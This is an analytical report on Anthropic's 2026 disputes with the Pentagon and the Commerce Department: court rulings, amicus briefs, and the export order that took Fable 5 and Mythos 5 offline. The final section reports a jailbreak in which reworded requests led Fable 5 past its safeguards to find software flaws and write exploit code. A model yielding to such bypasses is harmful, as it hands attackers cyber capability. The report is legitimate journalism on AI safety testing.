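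### The April refusal of a stay

Anthropic asked the court on 11 March to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April in an unsigned statement. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and found almost no precedent on them. They declined to predict who would win and based their decision only on the balance of harms.

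When it weighed the harms to each side, the D.C. Circuit counted only financial harm to Anthropic. The company had complained that it never got a hearing, but the judges thought a hearing was useful to it only as a way of keeping contracts. They also discounted its claim of retaliation for its speech because it had not shown that it was speaking any less. They were unsure how much money was at stake, since Amodei had publicly told customers that the "vast majority" of them would be "unaffected" and had told employees that the public saw Anthropic as the heroes and that its app was now second in the App Store. The judges still accepted that some losses would be irreparable, because Anthropic could not recover them from the government if it won.

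The judges weighed Anthropic's loss, which they described as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", against the military's freedom to choose its suppliers during what they called a significant ongoing conflict. They wrote that a stay would make the Pentagon prolong its dealings with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services". They also mentioned that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates containing built-in safeguards, that the two had recently disagreed about which military uses the existing policy allowed, and that relations had become bad enough for Amodei to call the Pentagon's statements "just straight up lies".

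Thirteen days before the ruling, Lin had said that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude whenever it liked, with or without a designation. If she was right, a stay would not have forced the Pentagon itself to keep using Claude, which would weaken the judges' argument. The argument is stronger for contractors, because without the exclusion the Pentagon would have had more trouble keeping Anthropic's models out of what they supply.

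The judges did agree to speed up the case, and set the hearing for 19 May. They told both sides to address whether the Pentagon had taken any specific procurement action that the court could review, and whether Anthropic can affect how its models work before or after delivery.

### What counts as manipulation

Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Rao joined it. Anthropic had argued that a supplier without ill intent cannot pose a supply chain risk, because Congress passed FASCSA to guard against hostile states and "other bad actors". The majority examined each verb in the definition and found no requirement of ill intent.

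The court gave the disputed words their dictionary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), "manipulate" meant "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" meant "to decline to grant or allow". (CCIA is a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic.) Under these definitions, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task creates a supply chain risk whatever its reasons, because it is controlling the product to deny the customer a use of it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas as accepting that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

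The wording supports this reading. Congress wrote FASCSA several years after Section 3252 and used "any person" instead of "adversary" and "manipulate" instead of "subvert". It also attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests the other items don't require malice. But lawyers usually read a general phrase at the end of a list, such as "or otherwise manipulate", in light of the items before it, and this list starts with sabotage.

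The majority's interpretation is also extremely broad. It covers even a vendor that locks a feature behind a more expensive licence, since that vendor is controlling its product so as to decline a use. Such a vendor would presumably be safe in practice, because the agency head must still make written findings on necessity and on milder measures. But those two findings are then the main limits on the statute, and judges are reluctant to second-guess an official on either.

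### Training as a means of control

The fact that helped Anthropic most in San Francisco was that it cannot reach a model running on Pentagon systems. It told the Washington judges the same thing, that it has no back door or remote "kill switch", but this did not help much. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that at the May hearing Katsas suggested setting aside both the "crazy rhetoric" and the worry about a kill switch, because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, described the dispute as mainly about trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

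The majority accepted that the danger lay in what Anthropic does before it delivers a model. AI changes quickly, so the Pentagon will want new versions, and Katsas wrote that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic trains each new version and decides what it will refuse.

The D.C. Circuit used Anthropic's own descriptions of its work as evidence of this. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, had explained that it trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom. Amodei had written that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Anthropic offers these as reasons to trust the model, but military commanders may be less pleased that a supplier has put values into their software.

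The majority thought events had already confirmed the worry. Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from carrying out government users' requests. There had also been the question about a military operation, which Bot Mutiny identifies as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to press reports in the court file, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's part in it. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, but Michael had written that it raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

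This reasoning has a gap. The two limits Anthropic refused to drop were contract terms, and it had no technical means of enforcing them on Pentagon systems. The risk the majority described comes from training. Connecting the two requires assuming that Anthropic would train a future Claude Gov to refuse what the contract forbade. That is possible, because the company trains refusals into its models and thinks Claude is unfit for autonomous weapons. But the evidence described in the two rulings includes no plan to do it.

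The majority could uphold the exclusion without such a plan. FASCSA covers the risk that someone "may" manipulate a product, and the judges held that they owed the Pentagon "more deference" on assessments of national security. However, every developer trains its models to refuse some things, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models. Anthropic differed from other developers in having refused what the Pentagon asked for.

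The majority also deferred to the Pentagon on whether it should have used milder measures, such as barring Claude only from work in which a refusal could lead to deaths. Katsas wrote that Hegseth could make "a clean break" and avoid the "delay, expense, and uncertainty" of examining every use of Claude by every prime contractor. Wanting to avoid those burdens is sensible, but nearly every milder measure takes some time and money. If that is reason enough to reject one, the requirement to consider milder measures will rarely protect anyone.

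### Notice after the decision

Under FASCSA, an agency head can delay notice because of an urgent national security interest but must still give it as soon as practicable. Hegseth claimed urgency and excluded Anthropic before notifying it. The company received a notice by email on 4 March and the supporting documents, including Michael's memorandum, on 19 March. Anthropic responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to change his decision. Anthropic then had a second petition before the court, apparently challenging that refusal, and the judges joined the two cases on 24 June.

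Anthropic argued that the claim of urgency was unfounded. The majority thought any mistake was harmless, because Anthropic had by then "already mounted a failed challenge" before Hegseth and could no longer show that the lack of an earlier hearing had hurt it. The judges also rejected the due process claim, holding that the Pentagon needed to move quickly and could therefore hear from Anthropic after the exclusion instead of before it.

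This makes some sense. By September, Anthropic had seen and answered the case against it, and it is not obvious what an earlier answer would have added. But the man who considered Anthropic's answer had publicly called his decision final on 27 February, and people find it harder to reverse a decision they have announced than to hold off from making one. And if a failed challenge afterwards makes up for the lack of notice beforehand, an agency can skip the notice every time without consequence.

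### A refused contract term

On the First Amendment claim, the majority agreed with Anthropic that its advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that excluding Claude was plainly a serious penalty. But they disagreed that the speech had caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage in which Katsas wrote that he could find "no causal connection between the two".

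He relied on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet throughout 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon took no action against it and offered it more work. Amodei published his long essay in January, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. The Pentagon acted against the company only when the talks broke down, within a day of Amodei's final refusal of the "all lawful uses" clause.

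That left the insults in Hegseth's post on X, which Katsas called "pungent". He wrote that such language is seldom a good guide to whether the government has acted lawfully. He also thought the post as a whole was about the contract. In it, Hegseth had called Anthropic's behaviour a "textbook case of how not to do business" with the Pentagon and again demanded unrestricted access for every lawful purpose.

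The post can fairly be read as being about the contract, but the insults are still relevant because a retaliation claim depends on motive, and officials seldom state their motives so openly.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson had sat on the panel that refused the stay, and that order records no disagreement from her. In September she dissented on the meaning of the statute. She concluded that FASCSA did not authorise the exclusion at all, so she did not reach the First Amendment claim. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk, which is the opposite of what she wrote.)

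She read "manipulate" alongside the neighbouring terms, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and argued that it therefore means "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also cited the law's legislative history, the record of what members of Congress said and wrote while passing it, as evidence that they were worried about "nefarious actors". A contractor that openly tells the government what it will not allow, and sticks to it, is not deceiving anybody.

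American judges have long disagreed about whether legislative history should count. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, sides with Henderson. He objects that the majority based key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. He also notes that Supreme Court justices with different outlooks have recently been willing to look beyond the text.

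Henderson argued that, under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulating its product, because enforcing the restriction would itself count as manipulation. The company that replaces Anthropic would therefore have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A supplier that rejects a customer's terms normally loses only that customer's business, but after this ruling, a supplier that rejects the Pentagon's terms may also lose the business of other contractors.

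Henderson's fear looks reasonable. The majority would probably reply that an exclusion still needs written findings from the secretary and review by a court, but it required little of those findings in this case.

### Why the two courts disagreed

Part of the disagreement comes from the different statutes the two courts applied. Lin held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" and that open refusal is not subversion. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under the narrower definition, so both courts may have interpreted their own statute correctly.

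On speech, the judges drew opposite conclusions from the same two years. The statutes cannot explain this split, because the same Constitution applies in both cities. During 2024 and 2025, the Pentagon was happy with Anthropic while the company both insisted on its two limits and campaigned for restraint in AI. Lin reasoned that the public argument must have provoked officials, since they had tolerated the limits for so long, while the majority reasoned that the refusal must have done so, since they had tolerated the advocacy just as long. The two inferences are about equally strong. The dates do not separate the two causes, because although the Pentagon had been pressing for its clause since September 2025, Hegseth ordered it into every AI contract only in January, the same month that the dispute reached the newspapers.

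The judges also differed on whether the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way regardless of the speech. Lin required that proof after finding that speech was a substantial motive, while the majority did not require it because it found no causal link.

The courts were also reviewing different measures. Lin was reviewing an order to every federal agency and a boycott by every military contractor, and a disagreement over two contract clauses does not easily explain either. The Washington judges saw a customer dropping a supplier over terms, which is common. This difference only partly reconciles the rulings, because Lin found that the Section 3252 designation was retaliatory too, and Hegseth made both determinations on the same day.

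Lin and the majority also disagreed about urgency. Lin thought that an official who allows six months to phase out a product does not believe it is an immediate danger. Anthropic had made a similar argument in Washington in March, noting that the Pentagon wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding contractors to use it. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had to act fast. It is hard to see why the Pentagon could keep using Claude until September but could not wait two weeks for a letter from Anthropic. A long phase-out doesn't prove that a product is safe, though, because no army can replace working software overnight during a conflict.

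Neither ruling overrides the other, because the D.C. Circuit's decisions do not bind a trial judge in California, whose rulings are appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The two accounts of Hegseth's motives can both stand until a higher court chooses between them.

### What contractors may still do

The ruling changed little inside the Pentagon, whose staff had been removing Claude since March under an order that gave them at most 180 days. It matters more to the Pentagon's contractors, who may not use Anthropic as a subcontractor on the department's work. The D.C. Circuit noted in its April order that the Pentagon had not stopped them from using Claude on work for anyone else.

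The uncertain cases lie in between, such as an engineer who uses Claude to draft code or a report for a Pentagon project. The law firm Wiley, in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, lists assurances that Justice Department lawyers gave in San Francisco. The lawyers accepted the use of Claude as a programming tool and said the designation would not apply where Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor on the project. But these assurances concerned the Section 3252 designation, which Lin has since cancelled, and the lawyers added that the Pentagon might forbid such use by some other route.

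FASCSA could be that route. The majority upheld the exclusion as a response to contractors integrating Claude into the department's systems, and it said the Pentagon did not have to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. A cautious contractor would therefore not want to rely on that distinction. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely. If many do, the exclusion will have some of the effect of Hegseth's unlawful commercial ban.

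### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court ("en banc"). To get a full-court rehearing, a company has to show that the panel's decision conflicts with earlier rulings or raises a question of exceptional importance, and Anthropic claims both.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out Anthropic's arguments for rehearing. The company contends that the majority's reading of the statute gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without requiring any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also complains that Hegseth claimed urgency in "a single conclusory sentence" and that the majority was wrong to call the lack of notice harmless. Its speech argument relies on Hegseth's own words and on Lin's finding of direct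 evidence of retaliation.

Anthropic's due process argument may interest the other judges most, because it concerns the court's own precedents. Anthropic argues that these normally require notice before a national security designation. The D.C. Circuit had said so in the Hesai case, five weeks before it ruled against Anthropic. Anthropic complains in its petition that an American supplier now gets "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".

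Full courts rarely grant such requests, but Morse expects this one to succeed because in three major cases since 2018 the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, though a divided panel and a contrary ruling in California also improve Anthropic's chances. The court had not decided by 20 November, and the exclusion stays in force while the judges consider the request. If they refuse, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

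## Employees, retired officers and others who took sides in the Pentagon dispute

On 22 April, fifteen groups and individuals filed amicus briefs (written arguments from people who are not parties to the case) supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. The next day, one person filed a brief supporting the government. According to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic's supporters included employees of OpenAI and Google, former heads of the armed services, civil liberties groups, trade associations, Catholic theologians, 149 former judges, and Leon Panetta, who ran the Pentagon under President Obama.

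Some of these people worked with the same organisations, so counting them all overstates how many reached their view separately. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, represented the AI employees and signed a letter to Congress with former defence officials. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote briefs for both Microsoft and the trade associations.

### The brief by OpenAI and Google employees

The Google and OpenAI employees filed their brief supporting Anthropic in San Francisco on 9 March, hours after the company sued, and in Washington four days later. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counted 37 signers, described as engineers, researchers, scientists and other professionals, and by August there were 38. The best known was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. They all signed in a personal capacity, so the brief does not commit either employer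 to its position.

Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) quotes the main technical passage, in which the signers wrote that even the best current models cannot choose and kill targets on their own "safely or reliably", and that the government should not have them for mass surveillance of Americans. The signers' expertise supports the claim about weapons much better than the claim about surveillance. People who build these models know how they fail, but they have no special authority on the political question of whether a government should watch its own citizens.

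The signers wrote that there are "various ways to establish these guardrails", which would allow Congress, rather than a company, to set the limits. Protect Democracy defends the contract terms as a substitute for laws and oversight that do not yet exist.

One signer, Alex Irpan (2026), explained his reasons in *Why I Signed The Amicus Brief for Anthropic v Department of War*. He thinks Americans are protected from surveillance today mostly because it takes so much work to compile everything the government holds on one person, and that AI could do this work cheaply. He would accept a less efficient government to avoid that. He opposes fully autonomous weapons, except perhaps for shooting down a missile already in the air when a human would react too slowly.

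The employees also argued that the blacklisting would "chill open deliberation" about AI among the people best placed to understand how it could be misused. Irpan's experience gives this some support, since he considered the risk to his career before signing, though he expected little harm. He and 37 others signed anyway, which counts slightly against the argument, but the list would not include anyone too frightened to sign.

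The brief is more credible because its signers were defending a competitor, especially after OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon. But they also had an interest in the outcome. Google has invested in Anthropic, which lists Google as an affiliate in its court disclosure statement, and anyone who works at an AI company benefits if the government cannot punish AI companies for disagreeing with it.

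### Letters to company leaders

By 10 March, a much larger group of nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter urging their own leaders not to supply the government with AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting, according to Nolan (2026) in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* quotes the letter as asking executives to "stand together to continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands. That wording suggests the letter came out before OpenAI made its deal on 27 February.

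A separate letter urged the leaders of Google, Microsoft and Amazon to turn the Pentagon down and to tell staff about contracts with "other repressive state agencies" such as Immigration and Customs Enforcement. It objected to much of what the administration does, so it is weaker evidence of what employees thought about Anthropic's two limits.

OpenAI's leaders still chose to work with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, the company's head of hardware and robotics, resigned in protest. She said that domestic surveillance without judicial oversight, and letting weapons kill without human approval, were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

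Nolan recalls a more successful protest in 2018, when Google employees objected to Project Maven, in which the company helped the military analyse drone footage. Their objections contributed to Google's decision not to renew the work. Amazon and Microsoft then took it over, so employees apparently have more influence over which company supplies the military than over what the military does.

No similar letter from AI employees supporting the Pentagon seems to have appeared, but this is weak evidence about what most of them think. Nine hundred people are a small share of Google and OpenAI's workforce, and employees who agreed with the Pentagon had little reason to organise because it was already getting its way.

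### Former officers and officials

Retired senior officers and former service secretaries (the civilian heads of the army, navy and air force) filed briefs for Anthropic in both courts in March. The Washington docket lists only the former secretaries on the April version and gives no reason. A group of former senior national security officials filed separately.

Some of the same circle had already written to Congress's armed services committees on 5 March. The more than 30 signatories were former defence officials and technology policy figures, including the former CIA director Michael Hayden, the former navy secretary Richard Danzig and the retired admiral William Owens. They argued that Congress wrote Section 3252 to keep foreign adversaries out of American systems, and that using it against an American company for keeping its safeguards would set a "dangerous precedent". They expected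 this to discourage innovation and weaken the United States in the AI competition.

The former officials appeal to the military's own interest, arguing that the Pentagon needs good suppliers and that these may stay away from a customer that can ruin them. Their experience running these institutions gives the argument some weight. But Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that he had many other vendors to choose from, and OpenAI proved him right three days later. The damage the former officials feared would take longer to appear and be harder to see, because companies rarely announce a decision not to bid.

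### Speech and surveillance

Civil liberties groups with quite different politics joined the case. The free speech organisation FIRE, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and two others filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). Like Anthropic, they argued that the Pentagon was retaliating against speech. They also made the bolder claim that Claude's safeguards are themselves protected expression, because people at Anthropic chose what the model would say and what it would refuse. If so, the Pentagon was demanding that Anthropic change its point of view when it demanded that the safeguards be removed.

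The bolder claim is hard to apply when the government is a customer. If the army hires a company to write a manual, it can tell the company what to put in it, and nobody thinks this violates the company's freedom of speech. The claim works better when the government punishes the company for refusing the job.

The argument that Claude expresses Anthropic's values also hurts Anthropic, because a model that expresses more of its maker's views gives customers with different views more to worry about. FIRE and its allies cited Claude's constitution as proof that the model carries its maker's values, and the D.C. Circuit later cited the same document as proof that Anthropic controls what the Pentagon's software will refuse to do.

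The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology focused on the danger of forcing AI companies to let the government use their tools for mass domestic surveillance. Much of that danger comes from data the government can buy. According to a leaked Anthropic memo that Irpan mentions, the talks failed because the company would not delete a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data", which covers information from commercial data brokers. FIRE et al. cite work on how agencies buy phone location data and on how language models can unmask anonymous internet users. If buying such data is lawful, an "all lawful uses" clause would let the Pentagon give it to Claude and would protect very few of the people in the data.

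Four human rights organisations filed in San Francisco in support of neither side because they thought Anthropic's limits were far too weak. In Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026), they allege that Claude is already helping the Pentagon commit war crimes in Iran through uses that are not fully autonomous. They also object that Anthropic's surveillance limit protects Americans but not foreigners living in the United States. The wording clearly supports this second criticism, since Anthropic's clause covers only "mass surveillance of Americans".

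### The risk to other suppliers

Several trade associations representing government contractors raised a more practical complaint. Filing together as Industry Trade Associations (2026), they described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Their members had built Claude into products, or used it to make them, and could not tell what they now had to remove. Some would have to redesign their government products to keep their Pentagon contracts. Members also feared that the government could treat them the same way without any prior "findings or process".

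Microsoft (2026) filed as a company on 10 March in support of an immediate temporary order against the designation. This was a bigger step than a letter from its employees would have been, because Microsoft sells to the Pentagon. The American Federation of Government Employees, a union of federal workers, also filed in support of Anthropic.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation filed a free-market brief in Washington. According to its law firm, BCLP, the foundation argued that the blacklisting denies Anthropic the scale it needs to compete abroad, and that the statute lacks an "intelligible principle", the guiding rule Congress must give officials when it grants them power. The objection to the statute is more serious if the law is read broadly, as the D.C. Circuit read it, than if it covers only saboteurs.

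### The case for leaving it to elected officials

In a post on 27 February that also contained insults, Trump made the serious claim that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the people he appoints. Hegseth wrote the same day that "unelected tech executives" should not decide the future of the armed forces. Voters can remove a president who misuses AI, but not Dario Amodei. If one supplier can rule out surveillance it objects to, another could rule out operations in support of an ally it dislikes, and commanders would have to plan around different private rules for each product.

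Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Nolan takes this as a veiled reply to Amodei. OpenAI had just gained a contract at Anthropic's expense, which gave Altman an interest in the dispute but does not make his argument wrong.

Anthropic accepted part of the argument. In a statement on 26 February, Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". In a January email quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, he presented the limits as based on how Claude behaves and where it fails, rather than as second-guessing the Pentagon. But the company also raised a moral objection, telling the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

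The Pentagon's argument is strongest on surveillance, because a manufacturer that objects to a lawful policy is trying to change that policy, whereas one that says its product is unfit for some use is informing its customer. Anthropic's defenders can answer, as Amodei did, that Congress never foresaw what AI makes possible. They can also say that a company that declines to sell is not giving anyone orders.

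Even if the Pentagon is right about who should decide, it could have got what it wanted by ending the contract. Irpan signed against the Pentagon but says the government is entitled to drop a deal whose limits it dislikes. He quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who thought the Pentagon should have responded by cancelling the contract and saying publicly that such limits are unacceptable. Ball also joined a brief for Anthropic in Washington. Both men accept most of the Pentagon's principle but object to the penalty.

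Joel Thayer, the America First Policy Institute fellow who later criticised Lin's ruling, filed the brief for the government. He was worried about a supplier having a veto. Cancelling the contract would not have fully resolved that worry, because other contractors could still have supplied the Pentagon with products that contained Claude.

### Which arguments reached the rulings

The outsiders' main arguments fared very differently in the two courts.

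| Argument | Made by | Judge Lin, August | D.C. Circuit majority, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blacklisting frightens others into silence | AI employees, trade associations | Accepted, citing both briefs | Found that speech did not cause the exclusion |
| Congress aimed at hostile actors | Former officials | Accepted for Section 3252 | Rejected for FASCSA |
| Claude's safeguards are protected speech | FIRE and allies | Relied on Anthropic's own statements instead | Treated training as control of the product |
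| AI is too unreliable for autonomous weapons | AI employees | Did not decide | Left the weighing of risks to Hegseth |
| National security cases get ordinary judicial review | Former judges | Reviewed closely | Reviewed, but with "more deference" |

The employees and trade associations influenced Lin less than her citations suggest. She cited them to show that the government's measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, a point the government had not disputed. The App Association's *U.S. District Judge Rita Lin Cites Small Tech Concerns in Ruling* (2026) says that she also relied on its brief when she granted the March injunction, but that is the association's own account of its influence.

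The judges in Washington accepted eight of the outside briefs in the same order that refused Anthropic a stay. The employees had argued that other people would speak less, but the judges considered only whether Anthropic was speaking less.

According to their law firm, Gibson Dunn (2026), the former judges argued that there is no "national security" exception to ordinary judicial review. Both courts did review Hegseth's decisions, but they disagreed over how much of his reasoning to take on trust, which a general rule in favour of review does not settle.

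In her dissent, Judge Henderson read the statute as covering only deceptive conduct. Her reading comes closest to what the former officials and the trade associations wanted. Anthropic's lawyers had argued for a similar reading, so it is impossible to tell whether the outside briefs helped persuade her.

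## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

While Anthropic was waiting for final rulings on the Pentagon's measures, it got into a second dispute, with the Commerce Department. The dispute lasted 18 days and never reached a court, so nobody has given sworn evidence about it. Public information about it comes from the two sides' own posts, three Commerce letters that journalists obtained, and unnamed sources, most of whom were aligned with one side or the other.

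Anthropic's relations with the White House had improved since the Pentagon fight but were shaky even before the release. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials first threatened Anthropic with export controls around the start of June, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. A person close to Anthropic told Axios that the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had cut off its access without needing to be threatened.

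### From Amazon's warning to the letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and warned him that the models could be jailbroken. Amazon's researchers had worded requests in ways that got Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and its main cloud provider, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*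 (2026) reported that Amazon was responding to a request from the administration, though Amazon would not discuss it. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 pm on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without explaining the threat. The deadline passed with the models still running. Bessent told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5. Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* says the company had 90 minutes to obey the letter, but more detailed accounts place the deadline earlier in the day.

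Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026). Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use them, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. He did not mention Amazon or a jailbreak, so Anthropic had to infer what to fix from the day's phone calls.

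### Why Americans lost access too

The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that Lutnick did not order a general shutdown. Americans inside the United States could lawfully have kept using both models, but to keep serving them, Anthropic would have had to separate them from all other users that same evening.

Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because some foreign persons live in the United States. A French engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa is a foreign person, while a colleague with a green card counts as a US person. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* used this distinction to correct a rumour that the order had locked out the Anthropic researcher Andrej Karpathy, who has a green card. An email address and a payment card don't show whether a user is a foreign person. Users of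 business accounts are even harder to check, because the customer decides which of its employees log in. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to consider whether they now needed controls on the nationality of their AI users. Anthropic might have been able to set up passport checks with a few weeks' notice, but it had no notice and faced the threat of prosecution, so it could be sure of obeying only by shutting everyone out.

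Officials probably didn't mind the full shutdown. They had spent Friday asking Anthropic to take the models down altogether, not to block foreigners. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites reports that the order was meant to force a complete withdrawal while the government assessed the models. If so, the administration used a power over foreign access to force a domestic shutdown that it had failed to get by asking.

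### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the administration's version on X on Saturday 13 June. He wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the government had then issued the order "reluctantly", Tom's Hardware reported. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official had accused the company of "recklessness". Anthropic called the matter a misunderstanding.

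| Question | Administration | Anthropic's side | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It opened the way to Mythos's cyber abilities | It was narrow and exposed a few minor, known flaws | Anthropic published tests of other models; an unnamed official cited the National Security Agency |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Amodei would neither fix the model nor withdraw it | The company never refused to resolve the issue | The models were still online when the letter came; the rest is one side's word against the other's |
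| How much warning was there? | Hours of requests | 90 minutes, with no details | Unnamed sources on both sides |
| Had officials accepted the release? | Anthropic failed to "honor" the June executive order | Officials knew the date and approved, or at least did not object | No approval document is public |
| Was China involved? | Officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access | Nobody raised this in the talks about the jailbreak | The letter cites foreign military intelligence; the suspicion comes from unnamed sources |

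On the first question, Anthropic has published the better evidence. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anyone can obtain Kimi, so taking Fable 5 offline did not deprive attackers of what Amazon had found.

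But *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reported that, after talks on 15 June, officials still believed users could disable some guardrails and reach Mythos's stronger abilities. Testing other models on Amazon's examples cannot rule that out. The thousands of hours of failed attempts at a universal jailbreak are more relevant, though the next tester might succeed. According to We Got This Covered, a senior official told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. Without details, this adds little to the government's case, because Anthropic agrees that the bypass worked and disputes only whether it was dangerous.

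Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, also made the finding look milder than it was. It described a few simple, known vulnerabilities and did not mention the exploit code, although Anthropic had already reviewed a report it believed to be Amazon's. The company disclosed the code on 30 June, along with the test results that made the code look harmless.

Whether Amodei refused is harder to judge. Both sides agree that he called the bypass narrow, and he did not withdraw the models by the deadline. A new safeguard probably takes longer than an afternoon to build, so pausing the models was the only remedy available on Friday. He may have offered to work on a fix but refused to pause the models, in which case Sacks could say he refused and Anthropic could deny it.

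The accounts of the warning are also partly compatible. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted by IAPP). Almost three hours passed between the deadline and the letter, and Fortune (2026) describes frantic calls after the ultimatum, so the official's "hours" and Anthropic's 90 minutes could both be accurate. The accounts of that morning conflict. An official told Axios that talks had begun early on Friday, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said that nobody had mentioned a national security threat before the ultimatum.

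The complaint about the executive order is weak, because compliance was voluntary and agencies were still working out the review procedure. Anthropic's side has also been inconsistent, saying in one version of its account that the government gave explicit approval and in another that it merely raised no objection.

The China theory came from Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. His source did not know which organisation had gained access or how. He also reported Anthropic's reply that the White House had not raised Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak. The earlier quarrel over the telecoms company makes it plausible that officials were thinking about China, but it does not show that anyone in China used the jailbreak.

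Officials also gave a reason for the order that Anthropic could not address by fixing Fable 5. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) reports one official as saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. A day later, Sacks wanted the order lifted as soon as Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic could not tell from these statements what would get the order lifted.

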